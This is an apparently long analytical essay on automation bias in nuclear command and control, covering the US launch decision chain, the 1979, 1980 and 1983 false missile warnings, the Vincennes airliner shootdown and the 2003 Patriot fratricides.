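# Automation bias, short decision times and human augmentation in nuclear command and control

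## How a nuclear launch decision is made and what automation bias is

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communication links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders. Warning officers see data on a screen, the head of government hears a summary of their conclusions, and launch crews receive a short coded message. All of them depend on machines for information about an attack, and in a surprise missile attack the decision-makers would have only minutes to judge whether that information was correct.

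Automation bias is relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers have studied it mostly in cockpits, cars, air defence units and laboratories. Direct evidence from nuclear command is scarce, because no country has ever launched on a warning and governments keep most of their drills and alarms secret. Researchers therefore have to infer how the bias might work there from other fields, and they first need to know who in the launch chain exercises judgement.

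### One warning through the American system

*Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* (Favaro and Schwarz, 2022) uses the American chain as its case because that chain is the best documented. By some estimates, it consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

Machines do all the work in the first stage of a missile warning, from detecting the launch to delivering the data to military commands. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a large rocket's exhaust plume almost as soon as the rocket leaves the ground, and send the data to ground stations for processing. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the data from there to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack; to Strategic Command,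 which runs the US nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

The warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command make the first human judgement. They must rate their confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America as no, medium or high. According to *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), a timeline by a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the system, the president is notified if the rating is medium or high. Analysts weigh intelligence and the state of the world as well as the warning data, since a lone launch on a quiet day is less likely to be an attack than the same launch during a war. But in a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous, this context makes a false alarm look more like a real attack.

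Ground radars detect the missiles later, once they are in mid-flight and within range. Computers then refine the estimate of where the warheads will land, and the teams confirm the attack or withdraw the warning.

Warning centres look for agreement between the satellites and the radars, a rule that officials call "dual phenomenology". The two sources must be independent and work on different physical principles. Sunlight glinting off cloud can set off a false alarm in an infrared sensor, as happened in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged an alert false. A radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes, and a sunlit cloud does not return the echo of a missile. A satellite and a radar are therefore unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, as two satellites of the same design might.

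*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, lists three checks on false alarms: the analysts' reading of the data, this rule, and the conference that follows. But on Blair's timeline, Strategic Command briefs the president at about the time the radars are only beginning to detect anything, and Knight-Boyle points out that a president could order a launch before they do. The rule also guards against a faulty sensor much better than against a fault in the computers that collect and display the data, where the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose.

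### The conference and the president

A conference here is a secure telephone or video call. Officers hold the first one among themselves and add more senior people as the evidence gets stronger. Many conferences never reach the president, and some end because the participants decide the warning was false. But in a massive surprise attack, officers would probably bring in the president at once. Accounts differ on how they would reach the president. Blair thought the head of Strategic Command might call the president's mobile phone, while two former officials told Knight-Boyle about a formal route through the White House Military Office.

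On the call, the head of Strategic Command describes the threat, explains the response options and their consequences, and recommends one. The options come from a book of preplanned strikes that a military aide carries near the president at all times. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may advise if the president asks them and they have joined the call in time. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reports that in some exercises and real incidents, none of the key advisers joined in time. The president can decide without anyone's agreement and may choose to do nothing.

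The president receives information from machines secondhand, through briefers. This may be changing. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Air Force was leading work on a tool to show a president the situation visually. The tool would be a decision aid, meaning a system that gives a person an alert, an assessment or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them.

Analysts disagree about how much deliberation would take place on such a call. Blair called the response to an apparent attack "a rote enactment of a prepared script", driven by checklists at every level. Chambers and colleagues answer that a launch is possible but not the default, that participants can go back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing options, and that officials have rewritten the conference scripts to sound more like a conversation. They disagree partly because they have different cases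 in mind. Chambers and colleagues consider a range of crises, some lasting days, while Blair's description fits a sudden large attack. Blair's case matters more for automation bias because the president would have little to go on except the warning.

### The order and the launch crews

Once the president picks an option, an officer at the Pentagon command centre asks for a code from a card known as the "biscuit" to confirm that the speaker is the president. The centre then converts the decision into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the time of launch, and codes to authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. The defence secretary does not confirm the order, and the rest of the chain of command only carries it out.

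The crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. If they match, the crews assume that the order came from the president, although Blair notes that the command centres hold those codes, not the president. Five two-officer crews together control a squadron of fifty land-based missiles. A crew votes to launch by turning its keys, and two votes launch the missiles even if the other six officers refuse. On a submarine, four officers reportedly have to take part. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

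### Launch under attack

Launch under attack means launching missiles after warning of an attack but before the incoming warheads destroy them. Many writers use "launch on warning" to mean much the same thing. The option exists mainly because the United States cannot move its silo-based missiles out of the way. Submarines on patrol can wait to launch because an enemy cannot find them.

Successive administrations have said that they do not rely on the option of launching before incoming warheads land. Chambers and colleagues accept this, and argue that a president would feel strong pressure to use the option only in a huge attack on US nuclear forces that looked likely to succeed. They consider such an attack extremely unlikely, but would still keep the option because an attacker who cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos has less reason to strike. But Blair quotes General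 Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that in practice planners had built a system that pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead landed.

The dispute bears on automation bias because a president who launches under attack acts on a warning and must trust the machines and people that produced it. Waiting for the first detonation would give the president proof of an attack.

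### Russia and China

Much less is public about the other large arsenals. Almost twenty years ago, Blair (2007) wrote that Russia's command and early warning systems, like the American ones, were geared to launch on warning, with a largely scripted decision at the top. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe NC3 structures as opaque and very different across states. In China, the term NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure for following events, planning, deciding and directing forces. Conclusions about where judgement enters the American chain may therefore not apply to Russia or China.

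### Automation bias and related terms

A car's collision warning system illustrates the terms used here. It sounds an alarm when it detects an obstacle ahead, and the driver decides what to do.

Suppose the alarm sounds on an open road. The driver can see that nothing is there but brakes hard anyway, and the car behind hits them. This is a commission error, which means acting on an aid's wrong advice. Another driver has stopped watching the road because the alarm will sound if anything comes up. A lorry pulls out, the device fails to detect it, and the driver hits it. This is an omission error, which means missing something because the aid did not flag it. A third driver, annoyed by a few false alarms, ignores the device and hits a stationary car that it had correctly detected. This is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice that should have been followed.

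Real drivers make such mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The system failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. People who know the technology well can also become inattentive. Weeks before the crash, Tesla's president had admitted in an email that he missed motorway exits while using Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

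In missile warning, accepting a false alarm would be a commission error, and dismissing a genuine warning could be a case of algorithm aversion. Operators could also make an omission error by taking the absence of a warning as proof that no missiles are coming. Blair's timeline assumes that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

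Calibrated trust means relying on an aid as much as its accuracy in the current situation justifies. The situation matters a great deal when the event is rare. In an invented example, a warning system never misses an attack and gives one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand. Over ten thousand years, it would produce about ten true alarms and a thousand false ones, so roughly one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. In a grave crisis, with the yearly chance of attack at one in ten, about half the alarms would be genuine. An officer who trusted the alarm equally in both situations would be badly calibrated in at least one of them.

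To show automation bias, a researcher has to establish that a person relied on an aid more than the evidence available at the time justified. A single error is not enough, because someone who relies sensibly on a good aid will sometimes repeat its mistakes.

### Being in the loop without judging

A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves. The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Other governments have made similar-sounding commitments, but Su and colleagues find no shared definition of "human in the loop".

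A person can meet that definition without contributing anything to the judgement. Missile crews are the clearest example. They are in the loop because no silo opens until they turn their keys, but their procedure requires them to check only whether two sets of codes match, not whether an attack is under way.

People whose job is to judge can end up in the same position. Imagine that a satellite wrongly registers a salvo of missiles. A warning officer rates the threat high, a commander looks at the same data and agrees, and the president hears it from the commander. Three people have now approved a single faulty reading. The commander and president add a check only if they have information that didn't come from that sensor, and the time and standing to act on it. Kahn and colleagues describe a similar civilian failure at the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the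 wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Staff accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them, even though they had far more time than a president would have during a missile attack. More time would help a president, but it would not necessarily stop people from deferring to a machine.

### Human augmentation

If people are the weak point, one response is human augmentation, which means using science or technology to improve or extend someone's abilities, temporarily or permanently. The definition covers both the amphetamines that soldiers have long used in battle and implants that are still experimental.

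Human augmentation could serve two purposes in nuclear command. Some devices, chiefly brain–computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or send signals to it, would speed communication between people and computers. Drugs, brain stimulation, and body sensors that show when an operator needs rest are meant to keep people alert and fit for duty. Faster communication changes how long a warning takes to reach someone and how easily that person can step back and assess it. Keeping officers alert helps them think more clearly, but does not change the information they see or the time they have to decide.

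Favaro and Schwarz present arguments that human augmentation would raise nuclear risk and that it would lower it. The first argument is that tying people more closely to computers would speed up the launch chain and leave less room to doubt a machine's output. The second is that detecting and treating fatigue and stress in the people on duty would prevent errors that might otherwise start a war by accident. Both could be right, because they largely concern different technologies.

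## The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Early warning crews have often had to decide whether to trust an automated warning of nuclear attack. Historians can reconstruct three such cases in some detail: a test attack that appeared on live American screens in November 1979, a faulty American computer chip in June 1980, and a Soviet satellite alarm in September 1983. The people on duty rejected the alarm each time, but for different reasons, and another crew might not have had the same evidence.

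### November 1979: a test attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD's operations centre in Colorado showed a mass missile attack on North America. The data came from a test scenario that had entered the live warning display. Defence Secretary Harold Brown described the episode to President Carter in a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memorandum.

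The operators could not immediately tell that the warning was false. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) notes that the screens showed what planners expected of an all-out attack, with missiles aimed at command centres, bombers and silos. The warning also appeared at several command centres, so it did not look like a local glitch. But those centres were all displaying the output of NORAD's computer, so their agreement did not show that the attack was real.

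The warning was recognized as false because the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also received some data directly from the sensors. Officers there noticed anomalies within sixty seconds. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and detected none. A threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president, judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

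By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wrote to Carter within two weeks of the false alarm that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went on higher alert. He had the commands' reports, but he also wanted to reassure the president.

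Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became defence secretary, told a more frightening story in his memoirs. In his version, William Odom, a military assistant, woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The story is secondhand and came out 17 years later, and the hour would also fit the alarm of June 1980. If it is roughly right, a senior official relying on telephone reports believed in the attack after officers with sensor data had begun to doubt it.

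The scenario was software for testing NORAD's computers, though the press wrongly blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. Engineers never reproduced how the scenario reached the live display. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its request failed for lack of funds.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD checked its lines to the other command centres by constantly sending them messages. These had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began to fail, and some of the zeros became twos.

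The first sign, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. At 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then quickly 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's reports to Carter, gives the sequence. In less than two minutes, the command had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false display, its screen showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

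NORAD's screens never showed any of this because they received their data by another route. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Officers gave three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different information.

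The alert continued after officers had concluded that the warning was false. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference itself triggers precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming. At Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, the president's command plane taxied into position before an officer told the crew to hold, according to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980). The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and the bomber crews stood down a minute later.

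On 6 June, NORAD put its computers back in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault recurred. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles while the Pentagon's showed six. A software fix meant to catch a repeat had not worked. The bomber crews started their engines again, even though NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays. The alert ended after 17 minutes.

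Starting the engines looks like a commission error, but it does not show that anyone trusted the machine too much. Strategic Air Command took this step even when it knew that the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape and the crews could easily switch the engines off again. Afterwards, the command told its duty officers to first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data under most conditions.

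Brown also told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same controllers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

### September 1983: Petrov's report

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early warning bunker south of Moscow. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike under cover of a NATO exercise.

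A computer algorithm reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, enough to raise the alarm to "missile attack". According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), a study by a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, the crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported to the next command centre that he judged the alarm false. How long he took is uncertain, because almost no Soviet documents on such incidents are public and most of the detail comes from Petrov's recollections.

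Petrov gave several reasons for judging the warning false. A surprise attack seemed unlikely to him despite the tension. Physics Today reports that his main reason was the number of missiles, since he expected the United States to open a nuclear war with a barrage, not with five. He also knew that the satellite system, which had entered service only the previous December, gave false alarms. Ground radars later showed nothing unusual, but they could not have seen incoming missiles until minutes after the launch.

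An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting. The picture came from the same satellites, but it was still a useful check because a person looking at it did not rely on the software's reading of the signal. Petrov's reasoning from the small number of missiles was less reliable. In Colorado in 1979, when the screens showed hundreds of missiles, the same reasoning would have suggested that the attack was real.

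### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

In the popular account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, suggests that an officer who trusted the system could have brought about a worldwide nuclear war, and uses the case to warn of automation bias. Favaro and Schwarz go further, writing that reporting the apparent strike "would result in a nuclear strike by the Soviet forces". They then ask what Petrov would have done if he had had a brain implant.

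Podvig's account of Soviet procedure contradicts this. Petrov ran only the satellite part of the warning system. The command centres of the early warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were above him, and the original alarm appears to have reached them automatically, so Petrov did not decide whether Moscow heard about it. His assessment went up the chain after the alarm and helped others reach the right conclusion, but Podvig thinks they would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway.

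Even if the General Staff had believed the alarm, it could not have launched at once, because in peacetime the Soviet system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for sending a launch order. Commanders would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to retaliate. Podvig bases this account partly on the work of Valery Yarynich, a specialist on Soviet command and control.

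The Soviet Union had practical reasons for waiting before retaliating. It had no radars far outside its borders to give it earlier warning, and it expected enough of its missiles to survive an attack that it could retaliate afterwards. In the early 1980s, it began preparing to launch while an attack was still in progress, but this plan also depended on detecting the first explosions.

Favaro and Schwarz's sentence is therefore too strong. A different report from Petrov would not by itself have led to a launch, and the most serious step Podvig considers plausible is a preliminary command. That command would still have been dangerous, because it would have removed a physical barrier to launch while Soviet leaders believed they might be under attack. Podvig is also describing how the system was supposed to work, but the surviving evidence is too limited to show how frightened leaders would have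 behaved. Blair, as noted earlier, described the later Russian system as geared to launch on warning.

The protection may be weaker today. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia or its allies. A 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects the wording may be meant to keep adversaries uncertain. If it reflects current procedure, an early warning officer's mistake would matter more than in 1983.

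### How far one alarm should change an officer's mind

Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences held between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. None of the detections was an attack. Warning crews who remember this history have good reason to doubt the next alarm.

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that the chance of an attack being under way on a quiet day, before any alarm, is 1 in 100,000, and that an alarm is 99 times as likely to sound if there is an attack as if there is not. The alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by 99, so odds of 1 to 99,999 become 99 to 99,999, or a chance of about 0.1%. An attack is now about 100 times as likely as before, but the alarm is still almost certainly false.

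A second alarm of the same quality, if independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 99 again and raises the chance of a real attack to about 9%. In a grave crisis, the starting chance might be 1 in 100. One alarm would then raise it to 50%, and a second independent alarm to 99%.

| Chance of attack before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After two alarms with one shared source |
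|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day: 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Crisis: 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The last column applies when one computer feeds both screens, so the second adds no information. Even partial sharing makes a second alarm much weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose each alarm sounds in 99% of attacks and 1% of the time otherwise, but one false alarm in ten comes from a shared fault that sets off both. Two alarms on a quiet day then put the chance of attack at about 0.9%, but an officer who treats them as independent will estimate 9%.

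An attack becomes less likely if an independent sensor that should have detected it by now shows nothing. With the same figures, this divides the odds of an attack by 99, which lowers the chance in the crisis example from 50% back to 1%. The American crews of 1979 and 1980 reasoned in much this way when a display showed hundreds of missiles but the satellites and radars detected none.

An AI system that fused all the sources into a single assessment could remove that check. Suppose it combined satellite data, radar data and intelligence and reported "attack, high confidence". An officer might think three sources agreed. But if the fusion software had caused the error, there would be only one faulty alarm, and the officer would not see that the radars had detected nothing. The officer could compare the sources only if the system also displayed their separate readings, sent by a route that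 bypassed the fusion software.

### What the near misses prove

Every known false alarm of this kind ended without a launch. Brown took the 1979 episode as reassurance that the system let people override computer mistakes. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. Good evidence supports both judgements. The crews could check the computer's output against the direct sensor lines, and they found the contradictions quickly.

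Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by the complacency about handling them. The political scientist Scott Sagan later argued that the same faults could have been far more dangerous during a serious confrontation, or if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. Such a coincidence was plausible. In March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one was unusual enough to prompt a threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have detected real launches at the same time as the false warning.

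Secrecy makes the record harder to judge. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes a seven-minute alarm caused by a computer error in a radar system, and *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes a radar that reported "with high confidence" a missile heading for the sea off Oregon. Procedure called for officers to bring in Brzezinski and Brown in the second case, but the officers did not do so immediately. The object was a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. The government declassified both memoranda only in 2013. Governments may still be withholding alarms that they handled worse, and if a false alarm had caused a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it.

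Even a complete record would contain few serious alarms. If there had been ten, each with a one in four chance of ending in disaster, the chance that all ten ended safely would still be about one in eighteen. Ten safe outcomes therefore cannot show that the risk per alarm is low, although they are evidence against the idea that operators nearly always act on the machine's warnings.

Soviet evidence also counts against that idea. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert. Staff at all but one recognised the mistake, according to Podvig. In January 1978, a radar commander showing his equipment to a visiting official ran a simulated Chinese attack without telling his superiors. The alarm reached the General Staff, and the early warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

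So automation bias is not inevitable in nuclear warning. But the people who overrode the machines could see that the evidence was contradictory, and none of them was already fighting a war. They also had low expectations of their equipment. Podvig lists the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems among the factors that reduced the danger, because operators were used to malfunctions and readily suspected them. People would rightly trust a more reliable system more, so they would be slower to question its rare mistakes.

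## Air defence errors: USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

The officers who rejected the false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were working in peacetime and could compare the computer's output with other evidence. Air defence crews in wartime often have no such evidence, and may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that their computer was tracking correctly. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft that they had mistaken for missiles.

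### What the ship's computer recorded

Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai on the morning of 3 July 1988, 27 minutes late, with 290 people on board. Military aircraft also used the airfield. The plane headed towards Vincennes, which had opened fire on Iranian gunboats four minutes before take-off.

The ship's Aegis combat system linked its radar, weapons and displays, and recorded their data on tape. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared those tapes with the crew's testimony. Taped data from the ship's radar and from the plane's transponder, a radio device that answers queries with a code, both showed the plane climbing steadily from take-off. It was at about 13,000 feet when the ship fired. The only identity code on the tapes was a Mode III code,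 which both civilian and military aircraft can send.

Aegis supplied accurate data about the plane but did not identify it as an airliner, so people had to interpret the data. Its radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one, and one of them labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification.

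### How the crew came to believe in a diving fighter

The crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter. The mistake began when the identification supervisor, using a separate device for querying transponders, briefly saw a military code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The device picked up replies only from a limited area, which the operator had to move by hand. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it took off, then left the area over the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew away. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code, because the weather that day was carrying radio signals unusually far. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screen.

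The supervisor trusted a machine too readily, since the main system never attached the military code to Flight 655. But the crew's next mistake contradicted the data on their equipment. The captain received correct altitudes until the plane was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the petty officer coordinating tactical information began reporting that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting, although his own console would have displayed a steady climb.

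Fogarty suggested that the crewman might have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or that he called out ranges and others heard altitudes. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist proposed "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit it. They arrived after the hearings had closed, and nobody could test their explanation. The crew's memories were unreliable, as several recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the plane reached only as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. The Pentagon repeated the mistake when Crowe at first told the public that the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

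Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other threw books and equipment off the desks around him. The large screens could not display altitude in real time, so he relied on his air defence adviser. The adviser could have read the altitude on his own console but passed on what the petty officers told him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said afterwards. One officer noticed the plane climbing and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

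The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same plane. Its captain judged that the plane was not a threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and was emitting no fighter radar. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a flight for pilgrims to Mecca. Their decision was easier because Sides was not in the gun battle and the plane was not flying towards it, but it shows that a crew could judge the plane correctly from the available data.

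Three officers disagreed about whether Rogers would have held fire if he had known the true altitude. Fogarty thought he might have if he had used Aegis as his only source. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the plane had come from a military airfield, was still closing and had not answered repeated warnings, and a climbing aircraft could still attack. Rogers had earlier planned to fire at 20 miles but waited because the plane was emitting no radar signals. This suggests he was still open to contrary evidence, which supports Fogarty and Crist's view. All three officers cleared Rogers of blame, but they belonged to his chain of command, so their verdict is weaker evidence than the tapes.

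One man apparently misread the plane's altitude, which the system reported correctly, and the men who relied on him did not check it. The shooting was not a case of automation bias, because the crew's belief that the plane was diving contradicted the system. Algorithm aversion does not quite fit either, because nobody weighed the correct altitude against another source and rejected it.

### The Tornado

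The Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. In Iraq in 2003 its task was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew queried the aircraft's identity, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

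The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, traces the error to several failures that coincided:

- Programmers had based the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile on the many types found worldwide, not on what Iraq was known to have. The criteria were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
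- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably in its power supply, and no cockpit warning told the crew.
- The battery had not loaded one of the two sets of identification codes that it needed. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
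- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training covered generic threats but gave little attention to recognising false alarms.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew made a commission error, but it is harder to say how far they personally showed automation bias. They checked the aircraft's identity, the silence seemed to confirm the computer's label, and they had little other evidence to weigh against it. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Defense Department news story. Much of the excess trust came from the organisation that wrote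 the criteria, the rules and the training. Kahn and colleagues' 2024 study of automation bias also uses Patriot to show how an organisation can build the bias into its procedures, and contrasts it with the Navy's management of Aegis, which relied more on human judgement.

### The F/A-18

Ten days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier after a mission near Karbala. A Patriot battery mistook one for an Iraqi missile and reported it to its command centre, which also recorded the flight path as that of a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was the target. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

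The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary, which found that these matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The summary did not explain why both batteries mistook an aircraft for a faster missile. Because both used the same kind of radar and software, the second report added much less evidence than the operators thought. The same was true of the command centres that shared one computer's output in 1979.

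Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that Patriot batteries operating close together sometimes made false targets appear on one another's screens. In the system's semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch. In automatic mode, which crews usually used, the computer fires unless the operator vetoes the launch within about 15 seconds. The paper says people blamed automatic mode for the shootings, but the official accounts do not support this. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and decided to launch. The command centre ordered the shot at the F/A-18, so a person could have been in the loop both times.

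### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

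Even a very accurate classifier can produce as many false alarms as correct ones when real missiles are so rare. The Board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so only a million times and mislabelled one observation in 100,000 as a missile, they would have produced ten false missiles alongside the nine real ones. An operator who saw the label would then have had a roughly even chance of facing a friendly aircraft.

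The Board criticised an operating protocol that was largely automatic and relied on operators who had learned to trust the software. This protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The Board also found that the identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that a battery could be "very much alone" because air defence systems did not share their data well. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

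### Why a general rule about trust would not help

If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been told to trust its computer less, it might have waited long enough for the computer to correct itself. The same instruction could have made matters worse on Vincennes, where the men needed to believe the altitude on their consoles over a colleague's shouting. Training to trust the machine more might have saved Flight 655, but the Patriot crews had received such training before the shootings.

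Distrust is also dangerous when the attack is real. A Patriot crew that always waited for more evidence might have let through one of the nine Iraqi missiles. Rogers knew that an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark the year before, and Fogarty listed that attack among the influences on Rogers's decision.

Crews need to know which outputs they can trust. The altitude on Vincennes was a measurement, and the radar and transponder agreed on it. The Patriot software's "anti-radiation missile" label was an inference from broad criteria and a missing reply. An officer could reasonably believe the altitude and question the label, even if one machine displayed both. Three shootings are too few to show how often people trust such outputs too much or too little, which is easier to measure in experiments.

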